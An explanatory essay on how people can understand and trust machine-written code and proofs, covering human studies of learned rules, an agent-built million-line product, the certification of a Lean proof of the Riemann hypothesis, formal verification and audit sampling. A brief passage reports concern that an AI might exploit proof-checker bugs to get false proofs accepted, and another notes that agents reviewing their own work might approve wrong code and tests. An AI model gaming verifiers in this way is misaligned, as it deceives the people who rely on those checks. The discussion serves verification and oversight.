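The second of these uses `p` to define `p`, so the reader has to see that it can repeat for any number of generations. Only 32 of the 78 students named the relation correctly, but 54 recognised the great-grandparent program, which had up to eight rules. Length was therefore a poor guide to difficulty, even among very short programs.

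Experience seems to matter too. In a pilot with 16 computer science students who had a strong background in Prolog and logic, 13 answered every question correctly, and meaningful names made no apparent difference.

### When an explanation makes people worse

Learned rules can also do harm. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) taught people a game that has the same structure as noughts and crosses but looks different. Players take territories on three islands and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource.

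The researchers' system learned a strategy for positions that the first player can win in one, two or three moves. The strategy relies on pairs. A pair is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty. To win in two moves, the player should make a move that leaves them with two pairs and the opponent with none. The opponent can then block only one pair.

The main analysis covered 58 people recruited online, all with middling scores on a first test. Half learned from practice positions with the correct answers. The other half also saw pictures and English text based on the machine-learned rules. The explanations helped people with two-move wins and made no clear difference to one-move wins. For three-move wins, people who had seen the explanations did worse than those who had not.

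Ai and colleagues propose two conditions that an explanation must meet to help. One concerns how many candidate programs a learner might have to consider. The researchers assume that people learn rules by searching through possibilities, much as the machine does, and that a group can cope with at most this many:

B = m^n × p^((1 + j)n)

Here m is the number of templates for a rule, p is the number of basic concepts, j is the largest number of conditions in a rule, and n is the number of rules the group can grasp. The game has four templates, two concepts (making a move and counting pairs) and up to two conditions per rule. Each rule has three places to fill, one for its conclusion and two for its conditions, which gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 possibilities. People recruited online seemed able to grasp two rules, so their limit is 32², or 1,024 candidates. A small group of students seemed to manage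 four, so their limit is about a million. The three-move strategy has seven rules, which gives about 34 billion candidates. Ai and colleagues expect an explanation to do harm when it exceeds the group's limit.

The other condition concerns the mental cost of using a rule. The cost of a run is the sum of the costs of its steps, and each name, unknown and square on the board counts as one. Take this position, with X to play:

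```text
x x o
. x .
o . o
```

The board costs 10, nine for its squares and one for its name. Finding the winning move in the bottom middle square costs 34:

| Step | What counts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a move from this board | `move`, the board and the unknown result | 1 + 10 + 1 = 12 |
| Find a move | `move`, the old board and the new board | 1 + 10 + 10 = 21 |
| Accept the answer | "True" | 1 |
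| Total | | 34 |

This covers only making the move, and a player must also check that it wins. Ai and colleagues predict no benefit for a question q if:

Cog(learned program, q) ≥ Cog(basic program, q)

Cog is the total work a program requires. The basic program uses as few concepts as possible to solve the problem, which in this game means trying moves and checking whether they win. The learned rule for one-move wins does the same thing, so it saves no work. For longer wins, counting pairs takes less work than going through the opponent's replies.

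| Moves needed to win | Rules in the strategy | Within the limit for people recruited online? | Cheaper than the basic program? | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | Yes | No | No clear difference |
| Two | 2 | Yes | Yes | Better |
| Three | 7 | No | Yes | Worse |

The conditions fit all three results, but that fit is weaker support than it seems. Ai and colleagues used written answers from the same experiment to estimate how many rules people could grasp, so they didn't predict the harm in advance. The three-move strategy also took longer to explain and was harder to use, either of which could have caused the harm. The cost formula treats every square as a separate item, although a practised player may see several squares as one chunk. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect, perhaps because many people already knew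 the game.

The written answers also show that people can use a strategy without being able to state it. Among people recruited online who had seen the explanations, only 2 of 37 answers about two-move wins described the strategy well, compared with 1 of 33 from those who had learned alone. Nobody in any group gave a good description of the three-move strategy.

### Can a language model explain the rules?

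In these experiments, people had to write readable explanations of the learned rules themselves. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this step with language models in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*. Their system learned to find a fault in an electrical circuit by choosing the test that comes closest to halving the number of possible locations. Several language models then explained the learned programs in English. Three models scored the explanations, and two of these had also helped write them.

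The researchers analysed results from 144 people. Forty learned alone, 62 received explanations from the language models, and 42 received short explanations written by experts. Everyone then chose tests for circuits, blocked water pipes and searches of ordered lists, which call for the same strategy. The three groups didn't differ significantly on any of these tasks.

Among the 56 people who had done well on their first question, the expert explanations clearly helped with circuits and the language models' explanations didn't. This was an exploratory analysis of a small group, so it needs repeating. The expert explanations were brief and focused on the main decision, while the models' were longer. The models were well behind those available at the end of 2026, and newer ones might explain the rules better.

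The scores were a poor guide to what people would learn. The judging models scored the generated explanations higher than the hand-written templates that had helped people in earlier experiments. They also gave high scores to some explanations that wrongly ignored the circuit's structure, and the researchers had to remove those explanations. People's ratings may be no more reliable. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested five ways of explaining a model's predictions and found that users' ratings didn't predict which explanations helped them anticipate the model's output.

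### Stepping through a whole model

Another way to judge a learned program is by whether a person can run it by hand. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) calls this simulatability. A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from input to prediction in a reasonable time. Researchers still use the idea. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, limits the depth of decision trees to keep them simulatable.

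A decision tree is a branching series of questions that ends in an answer. If every path has 20 yes-or-no questions, a person can reach an answer in 20 steps, but the tree has more than a million endings. Lipton therefore suggests distinguishing the size of a model from the work needed for one prediction. He also argues that rules and trees aren't automatically easy to understand, since a very large set of rules could be less transparent than a small neural network.

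Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) tested simulatability with 930 people in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. Each person worked out the answers given by a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum that gives a yes or no) and a small neural network, which chains several such sums together. For each model, they also predicted the answer after a small change to the input. Someone guessing would be right half the time on each task and about a quarter of the time on both.

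| Model | Ran it correctly | Predicted the result of a change | Got both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Slack and colleagues also counted the operations needed for each answer, such as looking up a number or comparing two numbers. In one tree, an answer five levels down took 17 operations, and one ten levels down took 32. People took longer as the count rose. They also became less accurate with decision trees, but their accuracy showed no clear trend with the other two models, perhaps because those varied less in size. People struggled with models needing more than about 100 operations, but all of these were neural networks, so the type of model may have caused the difficulty.

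People struggled for reasons beyond working memory. For the two models that required arithmetic, they had boxes for their intermediate results and could use a calculator. They still made many mistakes, and some spent more than half an hour on a neural network. However, they weren't necessarily programmers, and the models didn't represent anything real that might have helped them notice a wrong answer.

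### From a few rules to a large system

The programs that people learned from had only a handful of rules. A reader could check every rule and every way the rules worked together, which isn't possible in a million lines of code. These successes are therefore weak evidence that people can learn from large programs.

Failure with a small program is more informative, because if people can do worse after seeing an explanation of seven rules, readable rules aren't enough to make a system understandable. But the people in that experiment had less than an hour, and programmers may spend years on a system. According to Ai and colleagues, even chess experts had trouble understanding early machine-learned decision trees for endgames because the trees were so complex.

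The formula for the number of candidates can't simply be extended to large programs. With the game's figures, 20 rules would give about 10³⁰ candidates, yet people understand much longer programs. They learn one part at a time and treat each part as a chunk, so the limit can apply only to what someone has to learn in one go. Later research described by Ai and colleagues supports this approach, because explanations given in sequence helped people rediscover merge sort, another standard sorting method.

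Teaching a large synthesized system this way would require finding parts that make sense on their own. Invented helper rules could be those parts if they match ideas people already have. For example, `p1` is easy to learn because it means "parent". A search that rewards only correct answers doesn't favor such helpers, and may produce ones that people have no word for.

Researchers could apply Michie's test to one part of a large system at a time. They would give some programmers the code and others only examples of what it does, then ask both groups to predict its output for new inputs. If the group with the code did no better, they would have learned nothing from reading it that helped them predict its output.

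## How can millions of lines be trusted when nobody has read them?

Michie's test measures what people learn from a program, but people also rely on large machine-written systems without learning how they work. Two examples from 2026 are a software product at OpenAI with about a million lines of code, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, with more than 17 million lines. The product's builders trust it because it works well enough in use and they can repair it quickly. Mathematicians trust the proof because several programs have checked every step and people can read the short statement it proves.

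### A million lines with optional review

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes the OpenAI product, which a small team started in August 2025 with the rule that people would write none of the code. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, wrote everything, including the tests, documentation and tools for managing the project. In five months, the team merged about 1,500 changes, and hundreds of people inside the company used the product.

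Engineers could review a change before it was merged, but they didn't have to. They could hardly have read everything. Each engineer merged 3.5 changes a day, averaging about 670 lines each, and reading a day's changes at 200 lines an hour would take almost twelve hours.

Agents did most of the checking. Codex reviewed its own changes, had other agents review them, and kept revising until all of them approved. It could start a separate copy of the product for each change, click through it, and record videos of a bug and of the repaired version. It could also read timing measurements, so an engineer could ask for the service to start in under 800 milliseconds and Codex could check whether it did.

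The team also set rules that a program can enforce. Each area of the product has a fixed series of layers, from data types up to the user interface, and code in one layer may not use code from a higher one. Tools written by Codex reject any change that breaks this rule. The engineers had been spending every Friday cleaning up poor code, so they wrote down their principles and had agents search regularly for violations. A person can review most of the resulting repairs in under a minute.

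Lopopolo says the team organises the code for Codex to read, even if the style isn't what people would prefer. A file of about 100 lines points agents to more detailed documents. The team records its decisions in those documents because agents don't have access to engineers' conversations or memories. This might help people too, since developers often keep the reasons for their decisions only in their heads.

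The rule about layers is the most dependable of these safeguards because a program can check it completely, but it rules out only one kind of mistake. The two functions in the online shop that sold a lamp for the price of a rug could both be in permitted layers and pass the check. The other safeguards mostly depend on Codex's judgement. If Codex misunderstands what a feature should do, it may write the wrong code, write a test that expects the wrong result, and approve both. Users will notice some of these mistakes, but probably not a security flaw. Lopopolo gives no defect rates and doesn't compare the agents' reviews with people's.

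The team doesn't let minor test failures hold up a change for long, because it can correct mistakes easily. Lopopolo says this would be irresponsible if the project produced changes more slowly. It would also be hard to justify in software where one failure could do serious harm, however quickly the agents worked. The team doesn't yet know where human judgement helps most, whether the design will stay coherent over several years, or how the system will change as the models improve.

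### How a computer checks a proof

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number (one with a real and an imaginary part) and returns another. The function returns zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that every other input that gives zero has real part ½. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's AI, Claude, and released the proof on 20 November 2026. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an interactive map of the files, counts 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. They are in Lean, a language for writing mathematics so that a computer can check it. This is a complete Lean proof:

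```lean
theorem flip (p q : Prop) (h : p ∧ q) : q ∧ p := ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The part before `:=` is the statement that if `p` and `q` are both true, then `q` and `p` are both true. The part after `:=` is the proof, which takes the second half of the assumption `h`, then the first half. A proof checker confirms that `h.2` proves `q` and `h.1` proves `p`. If someone wrote the halves in the wrong order, the checker would reject the proof, because it would find a proof of `p` where one of `q` is required.

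The checker does this for every step, however many there are. It doesn't need an overall picture of the argument, so it isn't subject to the limits that make a long program hard for a person to trace.

### Certifying the proof within a day

Eight days before the release, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, set out four questions to ask before believing that a computer has checked a theorem. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) used these questions to certify the proof on 21 November.

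They began with the statement. Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had examined carefully. Since the definition predated the proof, Alpöge and Claude couldn't have adjusted it to make their task easier.

Next, people had to compile the proof, which means having Lean process the source files and work out every step in detail. Compiling a project this size takes a powerful machine. When Anthropic earlier produced a 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the Xena blogger ran out of memory and could compile it only after borrowing a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof and got the same result.

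Then they had to confirm that the proof was of Mathlib's statement. A theorem can have any name, so someone could prove that 1 + 1 = 2 and call the result `riemann_hypothesis`. Members of the community therefore wrote a separate file that contained the statement and relied only on Mathlib. Two tools compared this statement with what Alpöge's files proved and found an exact match. A Lean file can also declare any statement an axiom, which Lean then accepts without proof. Another check showed that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

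Finally, several proof checkers went through the whole proof. By then it was an exported file of about 62 gigabytes that contained only the steps, so no hidden program in the source files could interfere. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded when the checks finished on the day of the release:

| Check | Result | Finished (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
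| Compile all 175,187 files | No errors | 16:43 |
| Check every file with Lean's built-in checker | Accepted | About 18:17 |
| Check the exported proof with nanoda, written in another language | Accepted after 28 minutes | 19:05 |
| Check the exported proof with con-leche | Accepted after about 3 minutes | 21:19 |
| Compare the theorems with the separate statement file | All five match | 21:19 |
| Check every file with lean4lean | Accepted | About 21:55 |

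Some runs ended without a verdict, which doesn't mean the checker found a mistake. Older versions of two checkers couldn't check the proof because they didn't support one kind of definition in it. Five files exceeded lean4lean's default limit on the number of steps and passed when Sutherland raised it.

Using several checkers is worthwhile because a checker is also a program and can have bugs. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that people found several bugs in Lean's checkers during 2026, and that some worried an AI might exploit one to get a false proof accepted. Breitner hadn't seen an AI do this without instructions, but created the checker con-leche partly in response. It comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false statement, assuming that standard set theory is sound. The proof also addresses a possible flaw in Lean's logic, which every ordinary checker would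 share.

Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, so AI from the same company helped both write and check the proof. That would be a serious weakness in a code review, because the reviewer might share the author's misunderstanding. It matters much less here, because Sutherland published the exported proof and the commands, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks.

### The twenty lines people had to read

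Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* describes what a person still has to read. With the related theorems that Alpöge's files also prove, the statements come to 19 lines, or 24 with the list of axioms. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis has five main parts:

| Lean | Meaning | What would happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| `∀ (s : ℂ)` | For every complex number s | There would be no s to make a claim about |
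| `riemannZeta s = 0` | if the zeta function is zero at s | The claim would cover numbers that aren't zeros, and be false |
| `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)` | and s isn't −2, −4, −6 and so on | −2 would be a counterexample |
| `s ≠ 1` | and s isn't 1 | Nothing, as it turns out |
| `s.re = 1 / 2` | then the real part of s is ½ | There would be no conclusion |

The condition `s ≠ 1` shows how subtle such a statement can be. In ordinary mathematics the zeta function has no value at 1, but in Lean every function must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to give about −0.977 there. The mathematicians Kevin Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out that an early version of the statement left out the condition. If the value had been 0, the number 1 would have been a counterexample, making the statement false for a reason unrelated to prime numbers.

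A proof checker can't detect this sort of mistake, because it only checks whether a proof establishes a statement, not whether the statement matches what people meant. Xena gives a simpler example. By Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Someone who writes this in Lean for all "natural numbers" gets a statement that compiles but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

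Writing the intended meaning in Lean as well wouldn't solve the problem, because someone would have to check that second version against what people meant. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) argues that software requirements start out informal, so the step from a requirement to a formal statement must be informal too. A language model may be good at comparing a Lean statement with an English description, but its answer is a judgement, like a human reader's.

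Computers can still provide evidence. Artificial Wasteland removed conditions one at a time and used Lean to prove what changed. Mathlib also contains proofs of familiar facts about the zeta function, such as its zeros at −2 and −4. These facts would be unlikely to hold if the definition of the function were badly wrong.

People who read a theorem's statement also rely on the definitions it uses. For example, `riemannZeta` is defined elsewhere in Mathlib, and the statement of the Riemann hypothesis has the intended meaning only if that definition is right. The Riemann hypothesis needs little extra checking because many people already use its definitions, but other statements require far more reading. In 2026 the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. According to Xena, checking the statement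 would require reading about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them written by an AI and not yet in Mathlib. Xena's blogger hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most unusual groups on the list.

The blogger thinks the best evidence that the theorem is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof does rule out some mistakes, since accidentally leaving a group off the list would make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. But a mistake can also leave a statement true and make it easier to prove. If someone accidentally restricted Fermat's Last Theorem to cases where a equals b, every checker would accept a proof of that much easier statement.

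The phrase "checked in Lean" can mislead even when nobody has made a mistake. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did.

### Knowing that a theorem is true without knowing why

Mathematicians learned from the certification that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but almost nothing about why. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that Alpöge didn't release a paper explaining the argument. He first said the argument was more than 250,000 pages long, then said this was a joke and the real figure was 60,000. He expected most of it to be unnecessary.

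That guess soon proved correct. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked it with six proof checkers, and all six accepted it.

The shorter version adds little to the already very strong case for believing the theorem, but it makes the argument much more practical to study. At 200 lines an hour, a person would need 380 hours to read it, compared with almost 87,000 for the original, although few people could follow dense Lean at that speed. Sernau's team also produced an edition that is meant to be readable, which is about four times as long, at 300,000 lines. Judging by line count which of these two editions is easier to understand would therefore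 give the wrong answer.

Mathematicians have started to work out the argument, beginning with the steps around its hardest part. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* divides the proof into 14 components and places the main difficulty in a single estimate of sums over prime numbers. The steps from that estimate to the hypothesis are comparatively well understood. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems, explains those steps but still relies on thirteen unproved assumptions, some of which the Lean proof settles. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation that follows Sernau's and Rubinstein's work and also leaves one arithmetic bound unproved. Within two weeks, people could explain why the hypothesis follows from the estimate, but not yet why the estimate is true.

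Philosophers and computer scientists were arguing about such proofs long before language models. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that this proof isn't surveyable, meaning that no mathematician can check it from beginning to end. Anyone who accepts it relies partly on the computer having worked correctly, which is more like trusting an experiment than following an argument.

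This is also true of the Riemann proof, and much more of it was beyond what people could survey when it appeared. But the experimental evidence for it is unusually good. The certification could be wrong only if several checkers, written by different people and run on different machines, all accepted the same false step, and one of them has been formally proven unable to accept any. Human referees also miss errors, and probably few long proofs have had so many independent checks.

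De Millo, Lipton and Perlis doubted that people would trust formal proofs. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which they read the proof, explain it to colleagues, simplify it and use it in other work. They expected nobody to do this for proofs about programs, which are long and dull. In November 2026, mathematicians became confident in a proof before anyone could read it, which counts against part of that argument. They still needed a social process, but it covered the statement and the tools instead of the proof. People had spent years examining Mathlib's definitions, and dozens of them compiled the proof, ran different checkers and compared results.

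Explaining and simplifying proofs also matters because it helps other people learn and use the ideas in them. In September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration that AI companies' race to solve famous problems harms the subject. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, posted on Terence Tao's blog, Tao (2026) and the other signatories argue that solving problems is only a means to understanding. The solution of a famous problem used to be a sign that someone had found new ideas, which others could then learn and simplify until students could use them. A solution that nobody understands doesn't by itself give mathematicians new ideas to learn and teach.

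Others question how much this matters. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) replies that some mathematicians solve problems mainly to gain understanding, while others mainly want to solve problems and need understanding to do so. He doesn't think either attitude is wrong. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan agrees that knowing a theorem is true differs from understanding why, but he blames universities and journals for having rewarded results over understanding for decades.

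These writers disagree about what mathematics is for, not about whether a checked theorem is true. In software, whether someone needs to understand the code depends more on their job. Someone who plays a video only needs the player to work, but someone who has to change the player needs to know why it works. Unlike a theorem, a video player will need new features as users ask for them, and somebody has to work out what each feature should do and what it might disturb.

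### From theorems to software

A claim about a program can be a theorem too. The best-known case is seL4, a kernel, which is the core of an operating system and controls what every other program may do. Klein and colleagues reported in *seL4* (2009) that they had proved its 8,700 lines of C code always behave as a formal specification allows. The proof covers every possible sequence of events, so it rules out crashes as well as wrong results. A computer checked the proof, which is about 200,000 lines long.

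Klein and colleagues' proof assumed that the hardware worked, that about 600 lines of low-level machine code and the startup code were correct, and that the compiler translated the C faithfully into machine instructions. *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* (Sewell, Myreen and Klein, 2013) extended the proof to the translated instructions, which removed the need to trust the compiler. The whole effort took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), and that is why few companies have copied it.

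Anthropic and the company Theorem used Claude to make this kind of proof cheaper, and in October 2026 they announced proofs for 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) says the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software with unusual input. A typical test is a small program that feeds data to a library and checks whether it crashes. However long the test runs, it can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, since there are more than 10⁴⁸ different 20-byte inputs alone.

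The project converted these tests into specifications. OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) says that Claude then proved that the test programs wouldn't fail on any input of up to 64 megabytes. A program of 18,000 chip instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction. A proof checker can verify these lines, so nobody has to read them. Claude also found hundreds of bugs and prepared fixes for them, so some of the proofs apply to the repaired code and not to the versions people had been using.

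| | seL4 | The 123 libraries |
|---|---|---|
| What the proof shows | The code does only what a detailed specification allows | Test programs don't crash with a memory error |
| What it covers | Every sequence of events | Every input up to a set size |
| What people still have to trust | Hardware, start-up code, some machine code and, at first, the compiler | The formal description of the chip, and that the tests use the library as real programs do |

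For most of the libraries, then, Claude proved much less than Klein and colleagues did for seL4. A library can pass even if one of its functions always gives the wrong answer, as long as that function never mishandles memory. The proofs cover test programs that do one thing at a time, so they don't rule out faults that arise when several parts run at once. They also don't cover functions that no test calls.

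A program with a serious leak can still satisfy such a specification. The Python imitation of Heartbleed never read outside the text in `memory`, so a proof that all its reads stay inside that text would succeed. But the text contained Ana's password as well as the message. To rule out the leak, someone has to specify that a reply may contain only the sender's own message.

The proofs also concern programs compiled for RISC-V, a simpler family of chips than the x86 family used in most servers and many personal computers. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a complete x86 program running on Linux. Both projects work with the compiled instructions, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

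In some projects, an AI writes a simplified mathematical model of the code and then proves things about the model. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe a case where this approach led to 16 sets of fixes for one of Anthropic's products. They consider it an excellent way to find bugs, but point out that such a proof applies only to the model and to whatever specification the AI chose. If the model leaves out the code that fails, the program can still fail even though the proof is valid.

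### What people would have to specify

Claude can now write proofs that would have taken experts years, so the harder part is often deciding what to prove. Take the sorting function from the online shop. A programmer might specify that `sort_prices` must return a list in ascending order. This function meets the specification:

```python
def sort_prices(prices):
    return []
```

An empty list has no numbers out of order. The programmer could add that the result must contain exactly the same prices as the original list, which excludes the empty list. The altered bubble sort fails the first requirement, because the `[1, 3, 2]` it returned isn't in ascending order. But the two requirements allow the function to rearrange the original list, which is how the lamp came to cost 25. A third requirement, that the original list must stay unchanged, would prevent this.

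These three requirements fit in one sentence, and a reader can think about each of them. They apply to a list of any length and to any sorting method, including one that no person could follow. If a machine found a sorting program of ten thousand lines and proved that it met all three, the shop could use it safely without anyone reading it, provided it was also fast enough, which would be a fourth requirement.

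The Linux version of zlib, which compresses data, also suits this approach. OpenNET reports that Claude proved the code follows RFC 1950, a published standard for one compressed format. Engineers had written that standard to let different programs read the same files, so they had already decided much of what the code should do.

Nobody has a comparable document for OpenAI's internal product. Its builders can state some requirements exactly, such as the 800-millisecond startup limit, and a few rules about who may see which data might be short enough to prove. But most of a large product's behavior depends on small decisions about what each screen should show and what should happen in unusual cases. A complete specification would have to include them all. It would also keep changing, because users often discover what they want only after trying something.

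The specification would also be long. The main specification for seL4 had about 4,900 lines, more than half as many as the C code, even though a kernel's purpose is clearer than that of most products. At the same ratio, a million lines of code would need about 560,000 lines of specification. The ratio for another system could be very different, but if it were anything like this, the specification would be too long for people to read, just as the code was. A mistake in the specification would be worse than one in the code, because the proof would guarantee that the program repeats it.

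Some useful requirements stay short however large the program is. For example, "never read or write outside the memory set aside for the data" means the same for a thousand lines as for a million, and people can apply it without knowing what the program is for. That is why Anthropic and Theorem could treat 123 different libraries in much the same way.

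## What could an audit of a million-line synthesized system establish?

What an audit of a very large system can establish depends mostly on what the auditors are trying to show. Suppose AI agents have written an online shop with a million lines of code, and the company asks outsiders to examine it before it opens. The auditors could aim for any of four claims, from weak to strong:

| Claim | Example | What could support it |
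|---|---|---|
| A named part does what it should | `sort_prices` returns the same prices in ascending order and leaves the original list alone | Reading, testing or proving that one part |
| A stated property holds everywhere | No code reads outside the memory set aside for its data | A machine-checked proof, or a tool that enforces a rule on every file |
| No serious defect exists | Nothing in the shop can leak passwords, overcharge customers or do other serious harm | No single method; proofs of the most important properties and a search for everything else |
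| People understand the overall behaviour | The engineers can predict what a change to delivery costs will affect | Testing the engineers |

Proving that a stated property holds throughout a system is easier than showing that the system has no serious defects, because the proof covers only what somebody thought to state. Searching can find other defects but can't show that none remain. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) make this point about AI systems in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Testers had spent months on ChatGPT, yet users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

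Even a valid proof needs some auditing. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British research programme, Ammann points out that outsiders need good reason to believe a proof is about the system in front of them. If agents change the shop after proving something about it, the proof may not apply to the version customers use.

The claim about understanding is separate from the other three, since a team might understand the shop well enough to know that it is full of defects. Auditors could test this claim by picking twenty planned changes, asking the engineers what each would affect, and then making the changes in a copy of the system.

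### What can a random sample show?

Auditors who can't read everything might read some modules chosen at random. Suppose the million lines form N modules, k of which are faulty, and the auditors read n. The chance that they read no faulty module is:

C(N − k, n) / C(N, n) ≈ (1 − n/N)^k

Here C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n modules from all N, and C(N − k, n) is the number of ways to choose n from the N − k sound ones. With 10,000 modules of 100 lines each, reading 500 would take 250 hours at 200 lines an hour. If one module is faulty, the auditors have a 95 percent chance of not reading it. If ten are faulty, they have about a 60 percent chance of reading none of them.

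They may also open a faulty module and not see the fault, since careful readers miss a fifth to a half of known defects. If they notice a fault with probability d, the chance of finding nothing is about (1 − dn/N)^k. The last column assumes that they notice half:

| Faulty modules | Chance of reading none of them | Chance of noticing none of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 97.5% |
| 10 | 60% | 78% |
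| 60 | 5% | 22% |
| 120 | 0.2% | 5% |

Finding no faults in the sample is therefore good evidence that fewer than about 60 modules are faulty, or fewer than 120 if the auditors notice only half the faults in what they read. That could help a company decide whether an agent's work is generally sound. But it is weak evidence against a rare fault, such as the single missing check that caused Heartbleed. To have a 95 percent chance of opening one particular faulty module, the auditors would have to read 9,500 modules, and they might still miss the fault.

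These figures also assume that each fault lies within one module. The error that gave a lamp the price of a rug came from two pieces of code that each looked correct. Ten thousand modules form about 50 million pairs, and a sample of 500 modules contains about 125,000 of them. The auditors therefore have about a one in 400 chance of reading both halves of a particular faulty pair, and they would still have to think of comparing them. For a fault that involves three modules, the chance of reading all three is about one in 8,000.

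### Reading only the parts that can do harm

Auditors can do better with risk-based reading, in which they read only the parts that could cause serious harm. In the shop, these might be the modules that charge cards, store passwords and delete accounts, but not the code that chooses the colour of a button. If there are 300 such modules, one person could read them all in 150 hours, and the company could afford to have several people read each one.

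A harmless-looking module can do harm through another one. If the module that charges cards takes its amounts from a list that `sort_prices` has rearranged, customers will pay the wrong price. The auditors therefore have to include the modules that the dangerous ones rely on, and the modules that those rely on. If each module relies directly on five others, starting from 300 dangerous modules, the total could reach 300 × (1 + 5 + 25) = 9,300 in two steps, which is almost the whole system. The real number would be lower because many modules rely on the same few others, but the auditors can't know how much lower without an account of which modules rely on which.

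The agents that wrote the shop could supply this account. Agents at OpenAI already maintain the documents that describe a million-line product. But the auditors would then be using the agents' description to decide which code to leave unread, and a mistake in it could lead them to skip a module they needed to read.

A separate tool can work out the dependencies from the code. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, used one called CodeQL to count how many files each change depended on and how many depended on it. Tools like this are more independent than the agents' own documents, but they can miss indirect connections. For example:

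```python
job = settings["after_sale"]
run(job)
```

The settings file might contain `email_receipt` today and `delete_account` tomorrow. Nothing in these two lines connects a sale with deleting an account, so a tool that looks only for functions mentioned by name won't find the link.

The company can avoid much of this uncertainty by making unwanted connections impossible. It could run the password store as a separate program on a kernel such as seL4, so that other modules can reach it only through a few permitted requests. The auditors would then rely on the kernel's proof, check that the company had set the permissions correctly, and read the password store. Ammann provides some practical evidence for this approach, describing an American military research programme in which formally verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter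 that carries people. But isolation can't stop a module from misusing a request it is allowed to make, so a module with permission to charge cards can still charge the wrong amount.

Auditors can also misjudge which parts are dangerous. The 18-year-old flaw in EDK II was in code that handled error messages during start-up, and someone listing the riskiest parts of a computer might easily have left that code out.

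### What do AI reviewers add?

AI reviewers can read all of the code, so auditors don't have to choose which parts to review. Yang and colleagues tested how well these reviewers find bugs, using 1,000 changes to open-source projects that had each introduced a bug people later confirmed and fixed. The reviewers received the project's code and a description of the change, but weren't told there was a bug. The best one, using Claude Opus 5, identified the bug in its first five comments 71.9 percent of the time. A model from five months earlier identified it 47.7 percent of the time, and newer models have since come out.

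Each agent review cost about three dollars and took about ten minutes. The median change had 189 lines, so a million lines would take about 5,300 reviews of that size and cost roughly $16,000. A person would need 5,000 hours to read the same code once. These estimates are only a rough guide to an audit, because the agents reviewed small changes with a description of each one's purpose, and auditors may have no such description for most of a synthesized system.

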